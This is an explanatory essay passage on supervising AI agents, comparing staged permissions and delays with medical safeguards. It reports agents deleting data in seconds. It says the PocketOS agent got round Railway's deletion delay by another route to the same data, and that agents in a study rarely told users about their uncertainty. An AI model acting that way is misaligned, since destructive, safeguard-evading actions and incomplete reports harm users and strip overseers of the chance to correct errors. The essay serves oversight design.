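AI agents can act too quickly for human supervisors to stop them. The founder of PocketOS said the deletion took nine seconds, according to a Guardian article quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026). Nobody could have read the command, understood it and intervened in that time. Railway's 48-hour delay solves this by giving people time to discover the error after the command is issued. Such a delay would be useless for a vasopressor, which a patient in shock needs immediately.

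A delay or an undo function also helps only if someone learns what the agent did. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the earlier agents a way to reverse their actions. Agents that had held back became more willing to act. But of the 12 that acted after the search showed a count of two matches, 11 told the user about the uncertainty in at most half of those runs. An undo function could therefore lead to more uncorrected errors if users don't know they need to use it.

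### Widening an agent's permissions

Utah's prescribing pilots reduce physician review in stages as evidence from patients accumulates. Users of coding agents also reduce their review as they gain experience, but without fixed criteria. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let its agent run without manual approval about 20 percent of the time, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Many had apparently switched from approving each step to watching for problems.

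Personal experience is weak evidence about rare disasters. After 750 sessions without a serious loss, the true rate could still be as high as one in 250 sessions (the one-sided 95 percent bound). Some of those sessions may also have used an older model, and a good record with one model is not enough to justify giving the next one the same permissions. OpenAI found, for example, that GPT-5.6 Sol took severe unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, although both did so rarely.

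Developers of AI agents can collect evidence faster than medical researchers can. The vasopressin trial VASSPR took about a year and a half to enrol 3,959 patients, while one Anthropic analysis used 500,000 coding sessions. The same scale allows an error to spread before anyone has studied it. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Anthropic's coding agent allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. A doctor's wrong dose usually harms one patient, but an error in a widely used model can affect many people at once, as the GPT-5.6 deletions did.

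Agents also have far more ways to go wrong. If a sepsis policy chooses among 25 treatments, developers can examine each one and forbid the dangerous combinations, but they cannot list every command an agent might write. The PocketOS agent bypassed the delay on Railway's website by using another route to the same data. Written rules help with known hazards, but a restricted token or a sandbox also protects against commands that nobody anticipated.

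One way to widen an agent's permissions is to start with reversible actions. Anthropic's automatic mode lets its agent edit files within a project without review, because developers normally keep earlier versions and can inspect the changes. Riskier actions, such as running commands, go to an automatic reviewer.

Waghmare and Sufi's rule likewise lets an agent read data and make changes that can be exactly reversed, but requires approval for most other actions. In their replay of 1,209 harmless runs, the rule would have required 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 under a rule of asking before every change. Saving copies of files before the agent changed them would have removed only one of those requests.
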